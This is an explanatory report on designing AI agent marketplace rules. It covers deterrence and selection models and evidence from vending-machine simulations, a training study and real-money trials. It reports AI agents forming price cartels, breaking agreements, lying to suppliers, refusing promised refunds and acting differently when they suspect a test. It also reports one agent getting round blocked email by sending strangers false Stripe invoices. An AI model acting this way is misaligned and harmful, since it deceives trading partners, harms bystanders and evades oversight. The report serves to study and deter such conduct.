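# Designing rules for AI agent marketplaces so that competition does not reward ruthlessness

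## Agent marketplaces and how competition selects behaviour

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions for a person or firm, such as sending messages, buying goods or setting prices, without asking for approval at each step. An agent marketplace is any venue where many such agents make offers, agree terms and pay. The marketplace operator runs the venue and so can admit, rank, limit or exclude agents. Each agent also has a deployer, who puts it to work and receives its gains, and a developer, the company that trained the underlying model. When someone has a chatbot buy a television, the shopper is the deployer and OpenAI or Google may be the developer.

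If agents in a marketplace can earn more by lying to buyers or fixing prices with rivals than by trading honestly, competition will tend to favour agents that lie or collude, even if no developer or deployer wanted this. Marketplace rules can make such conduct less profitable, but they usually burden honest traders too.

People still have good reasons to want agents. To use a market, someone has to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side performs. Economists call the effort and expense of this work transaction costs, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents can do most of it very cheaply. (The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because of the cost of using markets.) An agent can collect dozens of quotes at once, and it can haggle for months because the only expense is computing.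 Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first where people already hire human agents, as in real estate and job search.

They also distinguish agents by who owns them. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user and carries the user's preferences from site to site. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform, which lends it to the customer for the visit. It has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer the customer towards what the platform prefers to sell. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for platforms, advertisers and model providers whose interests an agent may serve while it appears to work for its user.

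### One trade, from search to payment

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which AI agents did all the trading. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees with belongings to sell. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they would sell or buy and at what price, and their answers became their agents' standing instructions. The agent of an employee named Shy listed 19 ping-pong balls for sale. Another employee, Mikaela, had told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5. It chose the balls and offered $3, and Shy's agent accepted. No human approved the deal. Shy later brought the balls to the office, and the company settled up by adding each person's sales to a $100 gift card and subtracting their purchases. In the run whose trades the company honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over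 $4,000.

Commercial versions replace the gift card with a payment network. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets an agent pay through American Express, Visa or Mastercard within limits the customer sets, as Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*.

By the 2026 holiday season, many people shopped with AI but few let it pay. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites was 91% higher than the previous year. Yet agents acting on their own made less than 1% of purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Part of the gap arises because AI traffic includes shoppers who ask a chatbot for ideas, click through and make the purchase themselves. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026)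 counts only orders placed by an agent, across the merchants that use the company's fraud-prevention service. Over the long weekend, those orders ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, a large multiple because the base was tiny. Their average value was $218, against $98 for direct purchases.

Unreliable agents also hold the trade back. Wahba describes a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Only 23% of adults trusted AI to handle a transaction for them.

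In the orders Forter counted, a buyer's agent bought from an ordinary online shop. Marketplaces with agents on both sides are newer. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one in June 2026 where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) predicts much more trade between agents, "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight", in an unplanned economy closely connected to the human one.

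### Ruthlessness and hard bargaining

Ruthlessness here means gaining at other parties' expense in any of four ways. An agent that sells refurbished phones deceives if it lists a worn battery as new. It breaks an agreement if it takes payment for a one-year guarantee and then ignores the claims. It colludes if it agrees with rival sellers' agents that none of them will sell below $200. It expands at others' expense if it floods the marketplace with thousands of duplicate listings until buyers can no longer find anyone else's.

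The last of these can be hard to distinguish from ordinary congestion. Shahidi and colleagues point to the job market, where applying is now so easy that many firms receive several times as many applications as before. This makes it harder for employers to pick the right person, even if no applicant has lied or schemed. Whether crowding counts as ruthless is partly a judgement about whether the agent gains from the obstruction itself.

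Hard bargaining is different, and punishing it would defeat much of the purpose of using agents in a marketplace. In one run of Anthropic's experiment, a seller's agent asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. The seller got less than it asked for, but both sides knew the condition of the bike and either could have walked away. The buyer's agent also claimed to be poor, because its user had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, but this probably fooled no one because it had already announced a budget of $100.

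A workable way to distinguish ruthless bargaining from fair bargaining is by the source of the gain. A gain is ruthless if it depends on a false statement, a broken promise, a secret pact or the removal of the other side's alternatives, and fair if it comes from patience, good information or a willingness to walk away, even if the haggling is unpleasant. Bluffing about one's own highest price is hard to classify, but human markets mostly tolerate it.

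### What the other side cannot see

Misconduct succeeds because trading partners see only part of what matters. Hidden information is a fact that one side knows before the deal and the other does not, and the problem it causes is called adverse selection. Hidden action is conduct after the deal that the other side cannot observe, and the problem it causes is called moral hazard. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden information with used cars. A seller knows that a car is defective, but buyers cannot tell. In time, buyers expect every used car to be defective and offer low prices, so owners of good cars stop selling. The paper's example of hidden action is an employee who slacks off when nobody monitors the work. For the phone seller, the worn battery is hidden information, and hidden action might be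 shipping a cheaper model after payment has cleared.

Rauba and colleagues argue that agents running on language models are especially opaque. Such an agent acts on text that others never see, its reasons are hard to read from the model's numerical parameters, and it may compose its explanation afterwards. Their argument concerns a supervising agent that assigns subtasks to other agents. Strangers in a marketplace are in a worse position because they have no authority to inspect anything.

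One standard answer to hidden action is to pay for results. In a worked example, Rauba and colleagues consider an employer who cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. On a flat wage, the miner shirks and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes the effort worthwhile for the miner and raises expected profit to about $1,433. In a marketplace, a deployer who judges a selling agent by its takings also rewards results, but a successful lie raises takings just as effort does.

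### When misconduct pays

Suppose the phone-selling agent earns $5 on an honest trade and $20 on a dishonest one. The extra gain from dishonesty, g, is $15. Let p be the chance that somebody detects the misconduct and proves it. Let S be everything the seller then loses: the refund, any fine or forfeited deposit, and the future profit that a ban or a ruined reputation takes away. Misconduct pays when

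g > p × S

and it stops paying once p × S is the larger. That second case is the deterrence condition, a standard comparison in the economics of crime.

If the seller only has to return the $15, then at p = 0.1 its expected loss is $1.50, and cheating still earns $13.50 more per trade than honesty. To make honesty more profitable at the same detection rate, S must exceed $150, the profit on 30 honest trades. At p = 0.3, S need only exceed $50, the profit on ten honest trades. Any remedy has to reduce g or raise p or S.

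S is also limited to what the seller can lose. If a seller has $40 in its account and no reputation to protect, S is $40 even if the rulebook sets a higher penalty. At p = 0.3, the seller still gains an average of $3 per trade by cheating.

### Four routes from payoff to behaviour

Often nobody makes the decision that the deterrence condition seems to describe. Payoffs also determine which agents are in the market next month, and the tendency of behaviour with higher payoffs to spread is called selection pressure.

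Customers are one source of this selection pressure. Shahidi and colleagues observe that people want agents for their results, such as a sold house or a cheap grill, and therefore expect strong demand for performance figures, benchmarks (standard tests that rank agents) and word of mouth. A shop owner comparing two selling agents might see that one makes $20 a trade and the other $5, but the buyers who paid the difference have no say in the choice. Customers can only select for performance if they can tell good results from bad, and Anthropic found that people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse deals without noticing.

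Developers can produce the same effect in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is profit, and an undetected lie counts as profit, training makes lying more likely even though no one asked for it. This route may matter most because one model can power a very large number of agents. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This suggests that a deployer's instruction to be honest may not undo what the model learned in training.

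Reinvestment also helps the more profitable agents spread. A dishonest salesman can work only so many hours, but software costs almost nothing to copy, as Shahidi and colleagues note. A deployer whose agent makes a profit of $20 per trade can therefore spend the surplus on running more copies, which take business from agents that make $5.

Finally, rivals copy each other. Shahidi and colleagues record that OpenAI and Anthropic quickly copied Deep Research, Google's agent that searches the web and writes reports. A sales tactic is easier to copy than a product, since it may be only a paragraph of instructions. Stocker and Lehr raise the possibility of an arms race for better bots, which would favour whoever has the most computing power, data and skill. Deployers who would rather stay honest also feel pressure to copy their rivals' tactics, because they are losing sales.

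A short equation captures all four routes at once. Let x be the share of agents that are ruthless. On average a ruthless agent earns 20 − pS a trade and an honest one earns 5, so the ruthless lead is g − pS. If each type's share grows in proportion to how far its earnings exceed the market average, then

rate of change of x = k × x(1 − x)(g − pS)

where k stands for how quickly money turns into copies, customers or imitators. The term x(1 − x) is small when nearly all agents are of one type and largest when the market splits evenly, as imitation needs both somebody to copy and somebody left to do the copying. Game theorists know this as the replicator equation.

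If p is 0.1 and S is $100, cheating is better by $5 a trade. Suppose that a lead of this size raises the ratio of ruthless to honest agents by about 10% a week, a rate invented for this illustration. Ruthless agents that start as 1% of the market then need about seven weeks to reach 2%. They are half the market after 46 weeks and 99% of it after 92. An operator who watched only their overall share would see little change in the first few months. If S is $200 instead, cheating is worse by $5 a trade, and a ruthless share that starts at 50% falls to 1% in the same 46 weeks.

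Deterrence and selection thus depend on the same quantity, but they work differently. Deterrence requires an agent or deployer to estimate p and S beforehand and hold back. A credible threat may be enough, and in the best case nobody ever pays the penalty. Selection needs no foresight. An agent that lies because training happened to reward lying becomes less common only if penalties are actually imposed and reduce the money, customers or training score that would otherwise have helped it spread. The penalty therefore has to reduce the same measure of success that the gain increased. If a developer's training score records the $20 sale at once, and the fine reaches the deployer three months later, the training proceeds as though S were zero.

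### What the model leaves out

The simplest omission is the delay between the gain from a dishonest trade and the penalty. At p = 0.1, a deployer who values a dollar lost at the time of the penalty at 75 cents today will cheat unless S exceeds $200, rather than $150. A deployer who plans to have shut down by then will give the penalty little weight.

The equations use average profits, but people often choose agents on short records, which can favour dishonest agents. With p at 0.1 and S at $200, dishonest trades earn nothing on average and honest ones earn $5, so dishonesty should die out if deployers select on average profit. After five trades, however, 59% of the dishonest agents have never been caught, and each of these has made $100, compared with $25 for each honest agent. A deployer who copies the top-ranked agent will therefore copy a dishonest one.

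The values of g and p also change as ruthless agents multiply. Buyers grow wary, which lowers g, and investigators fall behind, which lowers p. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

The deterrence condition does not account for harm to third parties. If a false claim earns the seller $15, the buyer may lose $15 or, if the battery catches fire, a house, but the condition is the same in both cases. When sellers collude, the loss falls on buyers who took no part in the agreement. An operator could therefore satisfy the condition for a hundred small frauds and fail to satisfy it for the one that causes most of the harm.

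Mistaken penalties matter most for design, because they limit how far an operator can make up for poor detection with large penalties. If the operator wrongly penalises honest trades with probability q, an honest trade earns 5 − qS on average, and deterrence requires (p − q) × S to exceed g. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.02, the penalty S must exceed $187.50, which costs the honest seller an average of $3.75 of its $5 profit per trade. With p at 0.3 and the same q, a penalty of about $54 is enough, and the honest seller loses about $1.07 per trade.

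## Evidence on whether ruthless agents earn more

If ruthless agents earned less than honest ones, competition would remove them without any rule. Most of the evidence comes from simulated businesses, where researchers can read every message an agent sends and compare its conduct with its profit. In these tests, a single lie can clearly raise an agent's profit, but models that lie and collude do not reliably earn more than those that don't.

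An agent can earn more by cheating than by acting honestly and still not get ahead of its rivals. For example, a price cartel can raise the profits of every seller in the market, including any that stayed out of it.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

The most detailed results come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run small businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and operates one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It looks for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some simulated suppliers quote absurd prices or swap the goods after agreeing a deal, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

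In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately. Price wars are common.

Neither version fines anybody for lying. A supplier cannot look up what another supplier charged, and a rival who discovers a broken promise can do little except refuse to deal again or cut its prices. In the deterrence condition, p × S is therefore close to zero, and the test mostly measures g, the gain from misconduct. Ruthless agents should therefore do better here than in almost any real market.

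### The results of 2026

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a solo record of $8,018, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the arena, it organised a price cartel. It had also promised customers refunds and not paid them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won in the arena in April without any misconduct, which weakens the evidence from Opus 4.6 that ruthlessness and profit go together.

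Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) is a clearer counterexample. It describes five arena runs between GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 started every cartel but finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5's result may be partly because a seller outside a cartel can undercut it. But Fable 5 had also done worse than the older Opus 4.7 in the solo test, where there is nobody to collude with, so it may simply have been a weaker trader.

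Fable 5's reasoning was inconsistent. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pact that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed describes another case in which it rejected a cartel in writing while privately planning to match the other sellers' prices. Yet it would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is harmful. If so, it has learned a rough sense of p from training and will behave worst where monitoring is weakest.

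In other business simulations the company ran, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

In July, Claude Opus 5 went further, proposing or joining cartels in all six of its arena games. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site relaying a TechCrunch report, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke one. Opus 5 once abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, during which both competitors kept undercutting Kimi K3.

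Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being asked, offering rival operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A month earlier, Fable 5 had planned a similar arrangement to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. Selling stock to a rival is ordinary business and may help both sides, but the pricing condition makes it a way to control the rival, since an operator who relies on Opus 5 for cheap stock cannot easily undercut it.

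Press reports made the financial result look like stronger evidence than it was. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 to "competitive vending machine operation", but that figure is the average of its solo runs, in which it had no rivals. The balance therefore cannot include money from cartels, broken truces or wholesaling, though it may include some from the false competing bids that Opus 5 described to suppliers.

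By September the record had been broken, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the solo test with $15,515, having never lied. That month Andon Labs tested three newer models, each six times alone and then together in four arena games (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, a sharp change from Opus 5, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals, and its notes to itself included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

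GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. This is weak evidence that lying helps a model win, because all three models lied to suppliers and there was no honest competitor to compare them with. Four games is also a very small sample. If the three models had been equally good, there would still have been a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three games. GPT-6 Sol's high solo score is a better reason to think it was the strongest trader.

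The November results come from the solo test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, negotiated weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods.

### What a lie is worth

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. One of the September examples allows a rough estimate of g. Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per can of soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. The lie saved at most 35 cents a can, about a quarter of the cost, and probably less, since an honest request might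 also have won some discount.

A saving of that size, repeated over a year, would matter a great deal, because cheap sourcing is one of the two traits Andon Labs found in the most successful models. We would therefore expect models that lie to suppliers to have higher solo scores. The table lists every model with both a score and some description of how it dealt with suppliers.

| Model | Developer | Average solo balance | Seen lying to suppliers |
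|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $7,524 | No |

The six models that lied averaged $10,723, and the three that did not averaged $10,886. This comparison can't isolate the effect of lying, because all three honest models come from OpenAI and the models also differ in how well they plan, remember and haggle. Those differences are worth thousands of dollars and could easily hide a benefit of a few hundred from lying. The scores are also noisy. Each is an average of five or six runs, and the published margin for Opus 5 is plus or minus $2,094.

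Opus 5.5, which gave up cartels, earned $1,947 less than its predecessor, Opus 5. This isn't evidence that giving up cartels lowered its earnings, because both scores come from solo runs, where cartels are impossible. The difference is also smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's score alone.

The comparisons published so far are between different models, so they don't isolate the gain from lying. To measure that gain, researchers would need to run the same model many times and change only its conduct, for example by blocking every false quote before it reaches the supplier.

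Lying can spread along with skill even if it adds nothing to profit. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% of what GPT-6 Astra did, and a simulated year with it cost $104 in computing fees, against $810 with Astra. After these fees, their earnings are within $400 of each other. A deployer running a hundred machines on a tight budget might choose Sol because it is cheaper, and so end up with the model that lies despite neither wanting nor gaining from the lying.

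### Models that recognise the test

The models often know that nothing in the simulation is real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Such a model might cheat less if the customers were people. But *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that a co-founder of Andon Labs doubts models can tell a simulation from reality as dependably as a person playing a video game can. A model that cheats because it believes its customers are simulated will also cheat real customers whenever it mistakes them for simulated ones.

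Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These are quick experiments on a single task, and peralice calls them tentative.

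During Vending-Bench, Fable 5.2 recalled the paper that describes the test. According to 新智元, it suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was part of the test. It was partly right, since the test's public description warns of both. Andon Labs attributes only part of the model's poor score to the resulting caution. Still, a model that spends the year looking for traps may earn less and behave more honestly than it would in a real shop.

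Anthropic's audits increasingly link Claude models' awareness of being tested to their choices. Internal readings showed such a link in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the closely related Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company does not estimate whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. Its effect on Opus 5's conduct is therefore also uncertain. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and five days later Andon Labs published its report of the broken truces. The two tests put the model in different situations, and only Andon Labs' test scored it purely on money.

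Simulations therefore don't reliably show how often agents will cheat in real markets. They are somewhat better evidence of what cheating earns, but the simulated earnings depend on how easily a simulated supplier believes a false quote.

### Training on customers' approval

Vending-Bench tests finished models. An experiment at Stanford University instead looked at what happens when developers train models to win customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. (In a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

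For the sales task, the model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote two competing sales pitches, reasoning privately before each one. Twenty simulated customers, each a character with its own biography played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, compared the pitches, explained their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on these responses in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate only the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments, which should help it learn which parts of a pitch worked.

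After training on 1,024 products, the models wrote pitches for 1,024 new ones. The simulated customers compared these with pitches from the untrained versions. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked each pitch against the product description for false claims. El and Zou repeated the procedure with campaign statements for political candidates and with social media posts about news articles.

The paper's summary reports that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

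The 6.3% gain means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Except for social media, each set of headline figures combines results from different models or training methods. The 6.3% gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% increase came from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the vote gain came from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen, whose vote gain in that run was 2.4%.

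The next table pairs each win rate with the share of messages that contained false claims. "RFT" is rejection fine-tuning and "TFB" is text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate, RFT | Win rate, TFB | False claims before training | After RFT | After TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
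| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |

Text feedback won slightly more often on average, and the two methods had similar effects on harmful content overall. False claims became more common in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate, so training for approval does not always reward falsehood.

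The absolute numbers are also evidence that lies produced little of the gain in sales. After training with text feedback, Llama made about three more false pitches per thousand than before and won about 59 more comparisons per thousand than an even split would have given it. Even if each extra false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the lies would explain only about a twentieth of the improvement. Qwen, trained with rejection fine-tuning, made about five more false pitches per thousand but gained almost no sales from them.

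One likely reason training increases lying, even though lying hardly helps, is that rejection fine-tuning reinforces everything in a winning pitch. If a pitch wins because it is livelier, training also reinforces any invented detail in it. In an example from El and Zou, the original model's pitch for a Garmin watch case did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model praised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it called the case silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

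Real customers would be harder to please than the simulated ones, who never received the watch case and so could not return it or leave a bad review. S was therefore zero throughout. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could recognise and punish fabrications. However, the result did not depend on one particular set of characters, since most kinds of harmful content still increased when they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles. GPT-4o's judgements also mostly agreed with human ones in a check of 100 examples, though it was less reliable at spotting encouragement of harmful behaviour.

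Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the experiment does not show how strong the effect would be in a current model. It does show that training an agent for sales can make it less truthful, even when lying increases sales very little.

### Two trials with real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which seven agents each received $300, a real bank account, a computer, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. The agents had 72 hours and a one-line instruction to make as much money as they could.

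The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a code-auditing service and emailed people unsolicited free reports. When its email provider stopped it from sending more, it paid for a subscription to another, which soon blocked it too. It then realised that Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers, and sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work it had not done. In its reasoning, the agent called this "a legitimate workaround for delivery". An agent running on Grok 4.5 also turned to Stripe invoices after reaching its email limit, and billed strangers for $81. It had already collected job seekers' addresses from a public hiring forum and repeatedly emailed them offers to rewrite their résumés, until one of them started a thread to complain.

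Altogether, the seven agents sent 2,797 emails and $12,431 in false invoices. They earned no revenue, not counting $5 that the Grok agent paid itself. The bank accounts lost about $360, and computing cost another $2,800 or so.

The researchers stopped the two agents and cancelled the invoices once they learned of the complaints, so these results do not show that misconduct is unprofitable. Nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. The Qwen agent's invoices averaged $247, so one payment would have made it the most successful of the seven. More conventional selling did no better. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours, and its first 20 messages got no replies.

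Most of the harm was to people who were not part of any trade but had to deal with unwanted messages and bills. The switch from emails to invoices shows that blocking one channel may only lead an agent to use another.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, is a second trial with real money, and its agents work under rules of conduct. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to make the most profit from businesses they think up themselves. By early December 2026, all 15 businesses were losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177. Same Day Funeral Programs had lost the most, $503, while Exhibit Volume had lost only $18 but sold nothing.

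Comparing the trials can't show that rules prevent fraud at little cost, even though agents made no money with or without rules. The trials used different models and gave the agents different tasks and resources. One business in MMM-Bench lost more than any of Bottleneck Labs' agents had to spend. In the earlier trial, two of the seven agents sent all the false invoices, so leaving out those two models would have prevented the false invoices without any rules.

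A proper test would give the same models the same money and time, with and without the rules, and repeat each version often enough to separate the effect of the rules from luck. It would also need some agents that can run a profitable business, because when every business loses money, the results cannot show how much profit honest agents give up by following the rules, or whether dishonest agents would have kept their profits.

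## Identity and the problem of multiple accounts

When an email provider blocked the Qwen agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial, the agent bought an account with another provider and carried on. Marketplace operators have the same problem. If a phone seller can replace a banned account for free, the ban costs it nothing, so S is zero and cheating earns an extra $15 a trade however often the operator catches the seller.

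Suppose instead that the ban applies to the deployer, who would otherwise have made 1,000 more honest trades at $5 each, so S is $5,000. At p = 0.1 the expected loss is $500 per dishonest trade, and cheating is unprofitable even if the operator catches only one dishonest trade in 300. Bad ratings, fines and damages claims also have no effect if the deployer can escape them by opening a new account. Deposits depend less on identity because the operator already holds the money.

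Extra accounts also lower p. If an operator investigates an account after its third complaint, a seller with ten accounts can receive 20 complaints, two on each, without being investigated.

A lasting ban also does more harm to honest sellers who are banned by mistake. If the operator wrongly bans an honest seller after 2% of trades, that seller lasts 50 trades on average and makes $250. If it catches a cheat 10% of the time, the cheat lasts ten trades on average and makes $200. Honesty still earns more, but only by $50, because the risk of a mistaken ban has cut the value of staying in the market from $5,000 to $250.

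### From credential to ban

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that anyone dealing with an agent should be able to verify three things: that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted the action. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people give a calendar app access to their calendar or log in to one site with an account from another. In a marketplace, such a scheme could work like this:

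1. An issuer, such as a bank or the marketplace operator, checks who the deployer is. It signs a credential for the agent, a small file that names the deployer and contains the agent's public key. The agent keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The deployer signs a grant of authority, for example to sell phones for up to $400 each until the end of March.
3. The agent attaches the credential and the grant to every offer, and signs the offer with its private key.
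4. The marketplace checks the signatures and the expiry date, whether the offer is within the limits, and whether the issuer has cancelled the credential.
5. If the operator establishes fraud, the issuer cancels the credential and the operator puts the deployer on a list of excluded parties. The deployer's next agent then fails the check.

Most of the deterrence comes from the exclusion list. If the issuer only cancels the agent's credential, the deployer can ask for another one.

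Identity is harder to verify when an agent hires other agents. Each handover should narrow the permissions, so that an agent hired to write listings cannot also issue refunds. But no deployed standard lets an outsider verify a chain of several handovers, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). Revoking one authorisation must also leave unrelated ones intact. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that maps who authorised whom and can cancel individual links. A pricing agent that works for both a fraudulent seller and an honest shop would lose only the seller's authorisation.

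### What a ban attaches to

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the identity of a model, a configured agent, a running copy and the authority delegated to it. The table adds the deployer and compares what a ban would do in each case.

| What the operator identifies | Typical evidence | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Digital fingerprint of the model's parameters | Also removes every honest seller using the same model |
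| Configured agent | Fingerprint of its instructions and tools | A small edit to the instructions makes a new agent |
| Running copy | Short-lived certificate for one process | The deployer starts another copy |
| Delegated authority | Signed grant with limits | The deployer signs another grant |
| Deployer | Company record, bank account or identity document | Stops all the deployer's agents, unless it can obtain a new identity |

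Identifying an agent's model still helps predict its behaviour, since in Anthropic's book-trading experiment the model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. Few schemes identify the model, however. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, one developer objected that an agent's signature does not cover its underlying model. A deployer could therefore build a good reputation with an honest model and then switch to a ruthless one.

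None of these checks can establish how an agent will behave. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so an agent with a valid credential may still behave badly.

Many organisations do not yet tell their own agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If two agents share a key, a complaint about one of them can be traced only to the key.

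### Schemes in use and in draft

Payment companies have done much of the practical work, and *Provable Authority* (2026) lists three of their protocols. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the customer's approval as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, so an agent cannot use approval for a $20 cable to buy a phone.

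The companies are also trying to make their schemes compatible. In August 2026 about two dozen firms joined a group to standardise authorisation for agent payments (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). A month later Visa, Mastercard and Ant International started a "Know-Your-Agent" framework, which would let card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents while each company kept its own risk controls (The Straits Times, 2026, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*). These schemes mainly concern the agent that pays. An operator worried about dishonest sellers would also have to identify who deployed the selling agents.

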